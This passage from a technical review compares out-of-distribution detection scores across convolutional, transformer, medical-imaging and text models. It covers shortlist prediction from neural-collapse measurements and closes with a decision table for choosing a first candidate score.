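On the convolutional network, geometric scores became more competitive as the shift grew. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which distances and profiles performed weakly on near-OOD inputs. On the transformer, the leading near-OOD scores differed between datasets and included PCA reconstruction error, ViM, NNGuide, MaxLogit and Mahalanobis++. Kernel PCA reconstruction error was in the top group for three of the four datasets with mid-OOD inputs.

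Adding a middle category changed which detectors ranked highest. For CIFAR-100 on the transformer, eight scores were in the top far-OOD group when inputs were divided only into near and far. With three categories, kernel PCA reconstruction error alone led on mid-OOD inputs, while ViM and its residual led on far-OOD inputs.

Using FPR95 instead of AUGRC changed the conclusions little. In 83% of the 48 OOD comparisons, the best score by AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95. But the top groups were larger with FPR95, averaging 4.1 scores instead of 2.5, so it separated the scores less sharply.

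The two networks differed in both pretraining and design, so the benchmark can't show which difference changed the leading scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point to the arrangement of the features as an explanation. VGG-13's class means and output weights were closely aligned, as neural collapse predicts, with an average mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Classifiers with similar measurements of collapse also tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Testing whether collapse affects the rankings would require training networks with controlled amounts of it.

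They also tried to improve the scores by keeping only the main directions of the features before scoring. On VGG-13, this filter improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but Mahalanobis distance still didn't reach any top group. On the transformer, the largest gains came from filtering with the main directions of the predicted class. The filter is easy to try, but its effect depends on both the score and the network.

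### Predicting good scores from the features

If the arrangement of the features determines which scores work, a builder might be able to choose a score without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this idea in four steps.

1. Take eight measurements of neural collapse from a classifier's training data, such as how tightly each class clusters and how well the output weights line up with the class means.
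2. For each score, fit a logistic regression on the VGG-13 classifiers that predicts from these measurements whether the score belongs to the top group.
3. Apply the regressions to a new classifier and shortlist every score with a predicted probability of at least 50%.
4. Compute the *regret*, which is the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all the scores.

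The regressions were fitted on VGG-13 and tested on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The shortlists contained about 8 of the 22 scores. They cut average regret by 55% for near-OOD, 75% for mid-OOD and 80% for far-OOD, compared with always using CTM, the strongest single choice.

These percentages compare the best of eight scores with one fixed score, but a builder without OOD data doesn't know which of the eight is best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore also calculated the regret for random shortlists of the same size. The table gives regrets in thousandths of AUGRC.

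| Classifiers and shift | Predicted shortlist | Best single score | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, near-OOD | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-18, mid-OOD | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| ResNet-18, far-OOD | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned transformers, all shifts | 3.01 | 7.51 | 2.08 |
| Self-supervised encoders, far-OOD | 8.08 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| 47 ImageNet classifiers, all shifts | 1.05 | 4.64 | 1.25 |

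On ResNet-18, a random shortlist already cuts the regret by 30%, 61% and 44% for the three shifts. The collapse measurements add a real but smaller improvement. If half of the inputs are OOD, a difference of 0.001 in AUGRC equals 0.4 points of AUROC by the formula above, so the predicted shortlist improves on CTM by only roughly 0.5 to 1 point of AUROC.

The method fails on networks that are very different from VGG-13. On the fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did better than predicted ones. Kernel PCA reconstruction error was the best score in 22% of those tests, more than any other score, but only 28% of the shortlists included it because it had rarely been the best on VGG-13. Training the regressions on transformers instead raised the average regret to 12.03.

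The worst failure was on far-OOD inputs for DINOv2 and CLIP. These image encoders were trained without class labels, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added only a linear output layer. *Mahalanobis++* was the best single score in this case, but only 32% of the shortlists included it.

On the ImageNet classifiers, random shortlists gave nearly all of the benefit of predicted ones. The exception was a group of 16 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. For near-OOD inputs, their predicted shortlists had a regret of 0.30, against 1.03 for random ones. The evidence therefore supports the method only for closely related convolutional networks. Even for those, the builder needs the test procedure above to pick a score from the shortlist.

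### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Many practical classifiers see only one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up to their *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on eight such datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset as near-OOD inputs and used unrelated images as far-OOD inputs. The table gives mean AUROCs for ResNet-50.

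| Score | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.99% | 73.02% |
| Energy score | 81.74% | 72.88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.44% | 72.18% |
| ViM | 90.81% | 73.70% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.21% | 72.35% |
| Mahalanobis on DINOv2 features | 99.63% | 62.31% |

Mahalanobis distance outperforms MSP by 10 points on inputs from other domains. On new classes in the same domain, the first five scores are within 2 points of one another, so the choice among them hardly matters.

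The last row replaces the classifier with DINOv2, a model trained on varied images without class labels. DINOv2's features separate other domains almost perfectly but do much worse than the classifier's own features on new classes. Yang and colleagues combined the two by training the classifier on its usual task and, through an extra module, to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. They removed the module after training, so the final detector takes no longer to run. Mahalanobis distance on the new classifier reached 95.57% on other domains and 77.57% on new classes. This method improved results on new classes more than any change of score did, but it requires retraining.

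(They use the reversed definition of FPR95, so their error rates aren't comparable with most others here.)

### Medical scans

Medical results differ by task. For classifiers, no score beat MSP consistently at finding mistakes, while feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD.

Models that don't assign classes need particular care. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this with models that predict the survival of cancer patients from CT scans by outputting a risk for each of several time intervals. The OOD scans came from the same kind of patient but with different scanner settings, such as thicker slices. In the worst case, a change in exposure time lowered the model's concordance index, which measures how well it orders patients by risk, from 0.89 to 0.59.

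MSP's AUROC averaged between 50% and 55% for the four outcomes the models predicted, close to chance. The energy score's AUROC averaged between 41% and 45%, below chance, because a large output in these models reflects risk rather than confidence in a class.

Zhao and colleagues propose a score that subtracts the training patients' average risk curve from the new patient's curve and adds up the differences. Its AUROC averaged between 56% and 59%. The average curve is the same for every patient, so subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking. The score therefore ranks patients by their total predicted risk, so the result is not evidence for profile-based detection. Each test also had only 100 ID and 100 OOD scans, which gives an AUROC near 50% a standard error of about 4 points.

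How easily a shift could be detected had little to do with how much it reduced performance. Across 16 combinations of outcome and scanner setting, the rank correlation between the proposed score's AUROC and the loss in performance was 0.05. A builder who cares about wrong predictions should therefore measure them directly and not assume that the easiest shifts to detect reduce performance the most.

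### Text

Entropy and similar scores were slightly better than MSP for classifiers that sort user requests in the experiments reported earlier. Models that write text have no fixed list of classes, but there is a similar question about what information is lost by using a single score for them.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The OOD inputs were articles from other news sources, Reddit posts and chat conversations. Among scores computed from the model's output, *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability, had a mean AUROC of 63.75%. Entropy reached 79.30%, Mahalanobis distance 86.04% and nearest-neighbour distance 88.49%.

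The distances use the average feature vector of all the words, or parts of words, in a text, which can hide an unusual text. For example, suppose an ID text has two words with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has two words with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance computed from them can separate the two texts.

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average over words with learned weighted averages. Using features from the input text, their method had a mean FPR95 of 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. The gain was largest on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the inputs most similar in kind to BBC news, where AUROC rose from 68.95% with Mahalanobis distance to 97.48% with the new method. On a translation task, however, FPR95 fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%.

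### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a better score can't solve the basic problem, which is that these scores don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier can't tell which of its classes the input belongs to, and a large feature distance means that the input is unusual in features that help separate those classes. An entirely unfamiliar input can still get a confident prediction and a small feature distance.

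The fur seals in NINCO support this argument. The best detector accepted 98% of them, but a transformer trained on all of ImageNet-21K's classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly. The photographs therefore contain enough evidence to tell fur seals from sea lions, but the detector for the 1,000-class model didn't use it. The single-domain results also fit the argument, because training gave the classifier little reason to keep features that identify the domain.

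The first of three replies to the argument is that these scores work often enough to be useful, even though they measure something else. Pearce and colleagues found AUROCs between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence on common benchmarks. A builder can't assume similar results for a new kind of input, but can measure how well the scores work on it.

Many systems mainly need to avoid wrong answers. For these systems, it matters whether the classifier can tell its classes apart, and MSP and GEN are good at detecting mistakes.

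DINOv2's features, which don't come from a classifier, gave almost perfect detection of other domains but an AUROC of only 62.31% on new classes in the same domain. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the known classes, so a detector needs some information about them. Combining general features with the classifier's own, or changing the training, currently looks more promising than replacing the classifier, but detection of new classes in the same domain remains poor even with these approaches.

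None of these tests use inputs designed to fool the detector. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that small deliberate changes to an image can mislead even strong detectors, whether they use softmax probabilities or feature distances.

### A decision table

If the main aim is to catch the classifier's own mistakes, MSP or GEN is the first choice at every level of access, and tests on convolutional networks and transformers support this. The table is for detecting OOD inputs instead. Each entry is a first candidate to compare with MSP on the builder's own data. MSP should stay if the candidate's advantage is within the uncertainty of that comparison.

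| What the builder can use | Classes | Expected shift | First candidate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top few probabilities | any | any | MSP | Tested with the top 5 of 1,000 classes on CLIP; reasoning elsewhere |
| All probabilities | 2 | any | MSP | Mathematical: a shape score can't add information |
| All probabilities | about 10 | any | MSP or entropy | Tested: the two differ by about half a point of AUROC |
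| All probabilities | 1,000 | mostly far | GEN over the top 100 classes | Tested on six ImageNet classifiers |
| All probabilities and held-out ID inputs | 1,000 | far | KL Matching alongside GEN | Tested: the better one depends on the network |
| All probabilities and many held-out ID inputs | any, with several typical patterns per class | any | several profiles per class | Reasoning only |
| Logits | 10 to 200, convolutional network trained from scratch | near | energy score or MaxLogit | Tested on VGG-13 |
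| Logits | 1,000 | any | MaxLogit | Tested: mixed results, better with pretraining on more data |
| Features and labelled ID data | 10 to 200, convolutional network trained from scratch | mid or far | CTM or fDBD | Tested on VGG-13 |
| Features and ID data | 10 to 200, fine-tuned transformer | mid or far | kernel PCA reconstruction error for mid, ViM or its residual for far | Tested on one kind of transformer |
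| Features and labelled ID data | 1,000 | near and far | *Mahalanobis++* or relative Mahalanobis distance | Tested on dozens of ImageNet classifiers; add plain-colour images to the test |
| Features and labelled ID data | 4 to 67, all from one domain | other domains | Mahalanobis distance, on general pretrained features if available | Tested on eight datasets |
| Features and labelled ID data | 4 to 67, all from one domain | new classes in the same domain | no clear leader; consider retraining | Tested on eight datasets |
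| Features and stored training examples | few, each with separate groups of images | any | nearest-neighbour distance | Mostly reasoning; good results on CIFAR-10 |
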